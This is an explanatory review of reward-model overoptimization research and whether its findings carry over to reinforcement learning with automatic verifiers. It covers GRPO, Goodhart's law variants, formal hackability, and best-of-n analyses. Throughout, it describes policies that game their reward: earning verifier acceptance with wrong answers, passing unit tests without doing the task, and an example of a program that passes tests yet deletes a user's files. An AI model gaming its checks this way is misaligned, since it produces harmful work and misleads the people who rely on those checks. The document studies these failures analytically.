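# Whether reward-model overoptimization results apply to reinforcement learning with verifiers

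## How verifiers replaced reward models in reasoning training

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to a prompt, some procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the highly rewarded ones more likely. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

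The reward is nearly always a stand-in for what developers want, such as a helpful reply or a program that works. This stand-in, called the proxy reward, is a number computed by a procedure that is easier to run than a direct assessment of quality. The gold score is the measure that a study treats as true quality. Overoptimization is training or selecting so hard on the proxy reward that the gold score stalls or falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Reward hacking, a related term, means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended task, or that harms it.

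Most of what researchers know about overoptimization comes from studying reward models, which are neural networks that imitate human preferences. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, now get much of their reward from automatic checks instead.

### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model first writes two responses to the same prompt and a human labeller marks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a human would prefer. The reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) were GPT-3-style language models with an extra output that returned a single score.

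The policy then trains against that score, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes responses that score better than expected more likely and limits how far each update can move the model. A simpler method, best-of-n, samples n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the model's weights. Both methods move the distribution of outputs away from the starting model's, and researchers measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Many training recipes subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to the starting model.

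Reward models are vulnerable because they learn from a limited set of comparisons, while the policy keeps producing text less and less like them. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may score length itself, and the policy can keep lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies do this in other experiments. In their measurements, the gold score rose and then fell along curves regular enough to fit and extrapolate. Developers can collect fresh comparisons during training and fit a new reward model, but human labels are expensive.

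### Learning from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the reward model out of this loop and puts a verifier in its place. A verifier is any automatic check that accepts or rejects a response. The name RLVR comes from Lambert and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Tulu 3*, a published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. They kept the RLHF objective and changed one term in it:

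$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\,\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The function v returns a fixed bonus if the response passes the check and zero otherwise. Lambert and colleagues set the bonus to 10 after pilot runs and did not tune it. Their training set had roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with a constraint that a short program can test.

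Tülu 3 used PPO, which relies on a further network, the critic or value model, to estimate how good a response should be expected to be. The critic is often as large as the policy, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, so it costs a great deal of memory. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had already found a way to do without it. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and lets the group supply the expectation. If a group has G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

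$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the response more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to its size.

If a checker accepts two of eight responses to an algebra problem, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each accepted response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each rejected response gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If the checker had accepted only one response, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a correct response is reinforced more strongly when correct responses are rarer in the group. If the checker had accepted all eight or none, every reward would equal the mean, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

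The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the model becomes more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. The formula does not depend on whether the marks are right. If one of the two accepted responses in the example were wrong, it would still get +1.73, the same as the correct one, and a correct response that the checker rejected would still get −0.58.

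The best-known use of this loop is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, documented in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). Its developers skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples and began with reinforcement learning, using 16 responses per question and 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak (β = 0.001), and the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore kept the model near a recent copy of itself but set no fixed limit on how far it could move from the starting point.

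### What a verifier can be

The word "verifier" covers very different systems. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) sort verifiers by what they compare a response with.

Answer checkers extract the final answer from a response, put it in a standard form and test whether it equals a reference answer. They may compare the two answers as strings, as numbers within a tolerance, or with a computer-algebra test of equivalence. For mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could extract it.

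Execution-based checkers run the response. A program must pass unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. A formal proof goes to a proof checker such as Lean, whose core program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows.

Judge models are language models that score or accept responses, sometimes using a reference answer or a rubric of criteria. Developers use them for tasks that rules can't check adequately, such as those in medicine or open-ended writing. Even when it is called a verifier, a judge is a neural network that learned how to score responses, much like a reward model. Evidence about answer checkers may therefore apply poorly to judges, and results on reward models may transfer to judges better than to anything else in this list.

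All of these verifiers can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects. For example, if the reference answer is "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", a checker that compares strings marks it wrong. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite judge models that approved a response consisting of a single colon. The rates of both errors vary greatly between verifiers.

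Whether a response counts as an error also depends on the designer's goal. A correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is a success if the goal is a correct final answer, but Gupta and Joshi note that it is an error that the verifier accepted if the goal is sound reasoning. Most reasoning training rewards only the final answer. DeepSeek-AI chose this approach because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover.

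### Goodhart's law

The general idea behind overoptimization dates back at least to 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Gao and colleagues quote the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's law does not specify a mechanism, and the remedy depends on the mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), illustrates all four using height as a proxy for basketball skill.

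- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise that separates it from the goal. Height does help in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to a shorter player with more talent.
- Extremal: very high values of the proxy lie in a region where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
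- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but forcing the proxy up does nothing for the goal, because the one does not cause the other. Someone who wants to grow taller notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: another agent with its own aims learns what the proxy is and arranges to score well on it. Players who hope for a professional contract lie about their height.

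Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart the most benign kind and also the hardest to avoid. When it acts alone, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice in expectation, though its true value will be somewhat lower than the proxy predicts. With the other mechanisms, further optimization can make the outcome worse. Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects in their results, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they warned that their curves might stop holding once models could.

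A separate line of work asks when a proxy is safe to optimize in the first place. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns under the proxy, and J₂(π) the average it earns under the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if that set contains two policies π and π′ with

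$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, some change of policy looks like an improvement by the proxy and is a deterioration in truth.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because no change in which rooms are cleaned can raise the proxy score while lowering the true one. An incomplete proxy can therefore be harmless, though the paper stresses how easily a small change can make it hackable.

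The definition applies directly to verifiers. Suppose one policy solves 60 of 100 problems, while another solves 50 and gives wrong answers that the verifier accepts on 20 more. The verifier scores them 60 and 70, but their true scores are 60 and 50. Because the verifier ranks the worse policy higher, it is a hackable proxy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. It is a demanding standard because one such pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no real training run would move from the first policy to the second.

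### Why developers changed over

Verifiers replaced reward models partly because an answer checker needs no human labels beyond the reference answers and runs in a fraction of a second. Lambert and colleagues also had an experimental reason for using pass-or-fail rewards alone in Tülu 3. When they added a reward model's score, results were worse on grade-school mathematics and noisier elsewhere.

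DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. But DeepSeek-R1 also had to be helpful and harmless in ordinary conversation, which no rule can check, so the developers trained one reward model on 66,000 preference pairs and another on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking. In effect, they treated the older overoptimization result as a practical limit for reward models and assumed that the result did not apply to rule-based rewards.

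*Tulu 3*, the paper that named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), reports a finding under the heading "Overoptimization Happens". As Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all their benchmarks typically dropped, though it rose in one group of runs. Most of those benchmarks test abilities that the training problems did not exercise, so the drop looks more like damage to general ability than exploitation of the verifier. It still counts as overoptimization if the gold score is overall quality. For the final models, Lambert and colleagues kept a checkpoint from before the end of the run.

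Others have made a much stronger claim for verifiers. According to Gupta and Joshi, Srivastava and Aggarwal present RLVR as almost eliminating reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi paraphrase their reasoning as "a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker". They also report that the PRIME paper, which introduced a method for rewarding individual steps of reasoning in 2025, calls exact matching against a reference answer "unhackable".

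A compiler's result doesn't depend on how persuasive a program's comments are, whereas a reward model's score might. But a program can compile and pass every test in the suite without doing what its user wanted. It is therefore an open question whether a policy that can't sway its verifier with persuasive text can still earn the reward without doing the task and, if so, whether the gold score follows the curves measured on reward models.

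## Proxy and gold scores in reward-model training

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure the gold score at many points in many training runs. Human labellers would have had to make a large batch of new judgments at each point, so the researchers used a reward model instead. This gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI assistant from 2022, and they treated its score as the truth. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two responses the gold model would prefer.

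The training data consisted of 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, with a tenth held back for validation. The response with the higher gold score was always labeled "preferred", however narrow the margin, so the labels contained no noise. In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been trained to imitate human-written answers. Gao and colleagues optimized against each proxy with PPO or best-of-n and recorded the proxy and gold scores. They shifted both scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold score to have a variance of one.

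One prompt in their paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it selected a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores for single prompts fluctuate like this, but averages over many prompts give smooth curves.

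The averaged results support four claims. Any of them could hold for verifiers without the others.

- As optimization continues, the gold score rises and then falls.
- The rise and fall follow a particular formula in the KL divergence.
- Larger proxies lead to better gold scores, while larger policies do not overoptimize more.
- A KL penalty has the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early.

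### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues measure the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The KL divergence is in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms. For best-of-n and for reinforcement learning respectively, they found that the gold score R follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

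Each method has its own α and β, which depend on the proxy's size and training data. (This β is a fitted coefficient, unrelated to the penalty strength β in the RLVR objective.) A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/2β and has a height of α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1) with a height of βd. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the peak's location.)

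With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 0.9 when d = 3, a KL divergence of 9 nats. The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 9 nats corresponds to n of about 22,000. The gold score would fall back to zero at d = 6, or 36 nats, which would take more than 10¹⁶ samples per prompt.

With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak for reinforcement learning is at d = e², or about 7.4, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 55 nats. If β were 10% smaller, the peak would move to 106 nats, whereas the same change in the best-of-n example moves it only from 9 nats to 11. A small error in the fitted β can therefore make the predicted peak of a reinforcement learning run very inaccurate.

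The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it using data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), which they call a true advance prediction. They also checked the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to the early part of each run and extrapolating, but they had chosen its form after seeing the later data. That formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start. Versions without this defect either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. No formula fitted the proxy score satisfactorily, so the two formulas predict the gold score better than they predict the gap between proxy and gold scores.

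### What the KL divergence measures

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each reinforcement learning update starts from the last one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

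*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* concludes that KL divergence is a sound measure of optimization within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. A policy can drift in ways that increase KL without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL. OpenAI's earlier post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

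The formula used for KL divergence on the best-of-n axis, log n − (n − 1)/n, can greatly overstate the true value when rewards are pass or fail. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value when every individual response is improbable and n is not too large, which is a reasonable description of long text scored by a reward model. But suppose a model has two equally likely outputs and only one earns the reward. Further samples can't improve on a rewarded output, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

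### Proxy size, data and policy size

With the policy held at 1.2 billion parameters, larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same at every size, and only β had to decrease as the proxy grew. A developer with several small reward models could in principle fit this trend and predict the peak gold score for a larger one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) extends these size measurements to judge models.

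More comparisons also helped, but the gains were less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on four times as much data improved it substantially.

When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, the gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same proxy–gold gap. This is surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to find a proxy's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimization but performed better to begin with. Results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy were similar. However, the comparison covers only two policy sizes, both small by current standards, and Gao and colleagues note that a closer look might reveal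 trends they missed.

### The KL penalty and fresh reward models

Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty in only one set of experiments, and the results explain why they left it at zero in the others. At every penalty strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A penalty made the run settle at some distance, but an unpenalized run stopped at that distance had the same gold score. The penalized run had a higher proxy score, so the gap between its proxy and gold scores was wider.

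The result on the explicit KL penalty warrants the most caution because it comes from one combination of policy and proxy. Gao and colleagues also warn that it may be sensitive to training settings. PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update slowed the growth of the KL divergence and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

They expected more from retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during the run. Suppose that training covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model and the same coefficients. Each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k stages together give

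$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The fitted law predicts a gain of βd log k over a single reward model. This calculation assumes that distances add up across stages, and it must fail when the stages become very short.

### Reading the coefficients as Goodhart effects

Gao and colleagues connect α and β to the variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished. They begin with the regressional variant. If the proxy is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, and both are normal with mean zero, the expected gold score of a response with proxy score x̂ is

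$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the noise varies as much as the gold score, a response with a proxy score of 2 has an average gold score of only 1, and a response with a proxy score of 4 has an average gold score of 2. Under these assumptions, the average gold score keeps rising with the proxy score, so this mechanism can't make it fall.

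The paper therefore attributes the amount by which α falls below the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy's responses move outside the range on which the proxy was trained. On this reading, β shrinks with proxy size because larger reward models are more robust to unfamiliar responses, and retraining the reward model helps only with β. The interpretation fits the curves, but no experiment isolated the two mechanisms. The paper acknowledges that noise with a different distribution could also make the gold score fall.

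Neither coefficient represents the adversarial variant, which Gao and colleagues think could break these trends through abrupt phase changes.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Training uses no separate proxy, so it isn't obvious that overoptimization should occur.

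Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimization in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven settings per method for how far the model could move from its starting point. They measured quality by the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the one in the dataset. That share rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Under the looser settings, it peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

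The same shape therefore appeared with different algorithms and a different measure of quality, but the support for the exact formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The best-of-n formula is itself a quadratic in d, so these data can't be used to distinguish it from the reinforcement learning formula.

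Model size mattered here. The 1-billion-parameter models overoptimized almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In direct alignment, the policy also serves as an implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy. The finding is therefore compatible with the claim that larger proxies help, and does not necessarily contradict the earlier result on policy size.

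Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the preference pairs constrain the policy. Their simplest example has three possible responses and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two responses minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third response, which appears in neither comparison.

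### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the policy may spend, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

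The reasoning starts from selecting the best of N independent draws from a normal distribution. The best draw lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, and selecting it requires a KL divergence K of roughly log N nats, so the gain grows with the square root of K. But identifying the best draw requires comparisons. M comparisons cover every pair among only about √(2M) responses, and the best of those lies about √(log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Past this point, the comparisons provide no information for using a larger KL budget. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log M.

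Their experiments update the older design, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplying the gold score and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and found the highest gold score each proxy reached with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to separate it from √(log M), although statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the larger proxies. The trend persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

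The practical message is discouraging. In the bare formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

The law also differs from the older one in that it gives the most a policy could gain from a given amount of data. It levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, so the downturn must come from how a particular proxy misjudges unfamiliar responses, which the formula leaves out. Aouad and colleagues tested selection and reweighting of responses from a fixed model, without training a policy or using human labels. M has no obvious counterpart for an answer checker, which isn't trained on comparisons.

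### Limits of a synthetic gold model

All of these gold models are imperfect stand-ins for what people want. In the riddle example, the gold model scored the best-of-30,000 answer, the pothole one, at 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", at 0.48. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Human labellers introduce a similar gap when they choose a response that only appears to do what they intended.

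The proxy and gold models may also share blind spots. Both were versions of GPT-3 modified to output a score, and the proxy learned from the gold model's labels. If both overrate a response, the gold score rises with the proxy score and the experiment records an improvement. Gao and colleagues say that correlation between reward models might keep their results from transferring to real settings.

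In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, win rates with real annotators also rose and then fell as policies scored higher on the reward model. Simulated annotators reproduced the fall only after the researchers added variability to their choices. The researchers suspect that inconsistent human labels cause part of the overoptimization by making the reward model worse. Gao and colleagues found a fall even with perfectly consistent labels, perhaps because their proxies were much smaller than the gold model. The size of the effect in an experiment without label noise may therefore not predict its size with human labels.

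A gold model also has to be better than the proxy, and such a model gets harder to find as models improve. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still uses the proxy-and-gold design, but for the larger policies it replaces an 8-billion-parameter gold model with GPT-4.1 Nano so that the gold model is more capable than the proxy.

Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because the correctness of the final answer can serve as the gold score. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied best-of-n to 14 existing reward models on competition-style problems, with n up to 1,024. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the proxy and gold scores, then measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve. They calculated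 this measure once with a strong reward model as the gold standard and once with final-answer accuracy.

Kim and colleagues compared 16 ways of building a benchmark to predict overoptimization, and their rankings under the two standards were nearly the same. This is somewhat reassuring about synthetic gold models, at least when a strong one is available and answers are either right or wrong. But the study assumed the shape of the formula, and its proxies were still neural networks that return graded scores.

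## What theory predicts when the reward is pass or fail

With a reward model, best-of-n can keep finding higher proxy scores by drawing more samples. With a verifier that returns only pass or fail, the score can't improve after the first pass. The rise and fall in true quality measured with reward models therefore won't necessarily occur with such a verifier.

### Best-of-n on a single prompt

Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a sampled response to some prompt. Let the hacked share q be the fraction of accepted responses that are false positives, or accepted errors. Best-of-n has to break ties between accepted responses, so suppose it picks one at random and counts as a failure if none of the n samples passes. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The response it picks is then correct with probability 1 − q, however large n is. Accuracy is therefore

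$$A(n) = (1-q)\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that this formula is exact when the samples are independent. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.2, accuracy is 4% at n = 1, 32% at n = 10 and 79.5% at n = 100, and it keeps rising toward 80%. Accuracy (the gold score) is always the same fraction of the acceptance rate (the proxy reward), so the two rise together, although the gap between them widens.

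### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training has a similar result. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence has a known form, in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by e^{v/β} and then rescaled so that the total is one. If v is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one, this gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{e^{v(y)/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

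Every accepted response gets the same factor, whether or not it is correct, so q does not change. In the example above, optimizing with a penalty of β = 0.2 raises acceptance from 5% to about 89%. Accepted correct responses then make up 71% of the output and accepted errors 18%, still a ratio of four to one.

As β shrinks to zero, this optimum approaches the distribution produced by sampling until a response passes, as Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll*. That distribution's KL divergence from the starting model is log(1/p), or 3.0 nats when p = 0.05. A real run may move much further from the starting model, but the extra distance does not increase the reward. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) replace the KL penalty with a different limit on distance from the starting model and again find that the probabilities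 of all accepted responses are scaled by the same factor.

These results describe the best policy under a penalty, but they don't predict where a training run will end up. Without a penalty, every policy that always passes is optimal, even one that produces only errors that the verifier accepts, so the reward no longer determines q. DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes close to this case because its penalty was weak and repeatedly reset.

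### What a bounded reward rules out

A pass-or-fail reward removes the worst known failure of KL penalties. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. Whether a KL penalty protects V depends on how often X takes extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

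Suppose a policy shifts a small probability, c/t, onto responses with rewards above a high threshold t. This raises its average reward by at least about c. If the starting policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², and c is 10, the shift adds about 0.08 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy at t = 1,000 and only about 0.00015 at t = 1,000,000. If the true value is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, because almost all responses are the same as before. If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

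Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score too highly. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy.

A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, as Kwa and colleagues point out. In their informal account, a policy can hack more often or more severely. Under pass-or-fail scoring, hacking more severely gains no extra reward, because an accepted error earns the same as a correct response, but hacking more often still can. The reassuring theorem about light tails does not apply, because it requires an unbounded true value and an error independent of that value, whereas a verifier's errors depend on correctness by definition. Bounding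 the reward also does not bound the harm. A program that passes its tests and then deletes a user's files earns the same reward as any other program that passes.

### How a decline returns

In the best-of-n formula, an accepted error is no worse than no answer. In practice it is often worse, because someone may deploy a program with a hidden bug. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an accepted error is worth −1, and abstaining is worth 0. The net value on one prompt is then (1 − 2q)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). As n grows, this value rises and levels off if q is below one half, and falls if q is above one half. It can rise and then fall only when averaged over a mixture of prompts.

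On an easier prompt, a sample might be correct with probability 0.04 and wrong but accepted with probability 0.01, so 20% of accepted samples would be wrong. On a harder prompt, where the probability of a correct sample is 0.0005 and the probability of an accepted error is still 0.01, about 95% would be wrong.

| Samples per prompt | Easier prompt | Harder prompt | Mean net value |
|---|---|---|---|
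| 1 | 0.030 | −0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.241 | −0.091 | 0.075 |
| 29 | 0.464 | −0.239 | 0.113 |
| 100 | 0.596 | −0.590 | 0.003 |
| No limit | 0.600 | −0.905 | −0.152 |

Early samples mostly add correct answers on the easier prompt. Once that prompt almost always has an accepted answer, further samples mostly turn abstentions on the harder prompt into accepted errors. The mean net value peaks at n = 29 and becomes negative soon after n = 100. The hacked share of submitted answers across both prompts rises from 33% at n = 1 to 58% in the limit, although it stays constant on each prompt. For a policy at the KL optimum, acceptance likewise approaches 100% on both prompts as the penalty weakens, and the mean net value approaches the same limit, −0.152.

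Both ingredients are necessary. If accepted errors cost nothing, the value on each prompt can only rise with n, and so can the average.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real code. They generated 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and simulated drawing up to K of them until one passed the original unit tests. They then used a much larger hidden test suite to check whether the accepted program was correct. They gave correct programs a value of 1 and tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 for accepted errors. With a nonzero penalty, the curves of value against K bent down, and the best K was often 5 or less even though they assigned no penalty to computation. For some weak models with a high penalty, it was best not to sample at all. They explain, as in the example above, that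 problems that need many attempts tend to be harder and that accepted errors are more common on them.

They also compared the ceiling across models. Weaker models had a larger hacked share, and for several of them, accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, a gap that no amount of resampling could close. The trend came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

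Iyengar reports that among wrong programs, those from more capable models are more likely to pass. This and the seemingly opposite result above can both be true, because they concern different fractions and a capable model writes fewer wrong programs but subtler ones. Iyengar also shows that, at a given n, accepted errors can reduce accuracy by at most n times the average rate at which the verifier accepts wrong responses. With a rate of one in a thousand and n = 10, the loss is at most one percentage point, so a small experiment can make a verifier that accepts some wrong responses look perfect.

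### Verifiers with graded scores

Some verifiers, including many judge models, return a score, and the user chooses a threshold for acceptance. Dorner and colleagues describe such a verifier by its ROC curve, which plots the fraction of correct responses accepted against the fraction of wrong responses accepted as the threshold varies. If π is the model's starting accuracy, T the fraction of correct responses accepted and F the fraction of wrong ones accepted, then sampling until one passes gives an accuracy of

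$$\frac{T\pi}{T\pi + F(1-\pi)}$$

A stricter threshold requires more samples and moves the verifier along the curve towards the origin, where it accepts almost nothing. If the curve starts at the origin, its slope there determines the limit on accuracy. A slope of 10 means that, at the strictest thresholds, the verifier is ten times as likely to accept a correct response as a wrong one. With that slope and a starting accuracy of 30%, accuracy cannot rise above 81%, however many samples are drawn. Best-of-n has the same limit.

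Dorner and colleagues show that best-of-n accuracy can fall as n grows only if the verifier's ROC curve is non-concave, which typically happens when the highest scores are less reliable than slightly lower ones. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, and ties are broken at random, accuracy can fall only if it accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones. A judge model that gives its highest scores to a few persuasive wrong answers can produce the same decline seen with reward models, even when every answer is either right or wrong.

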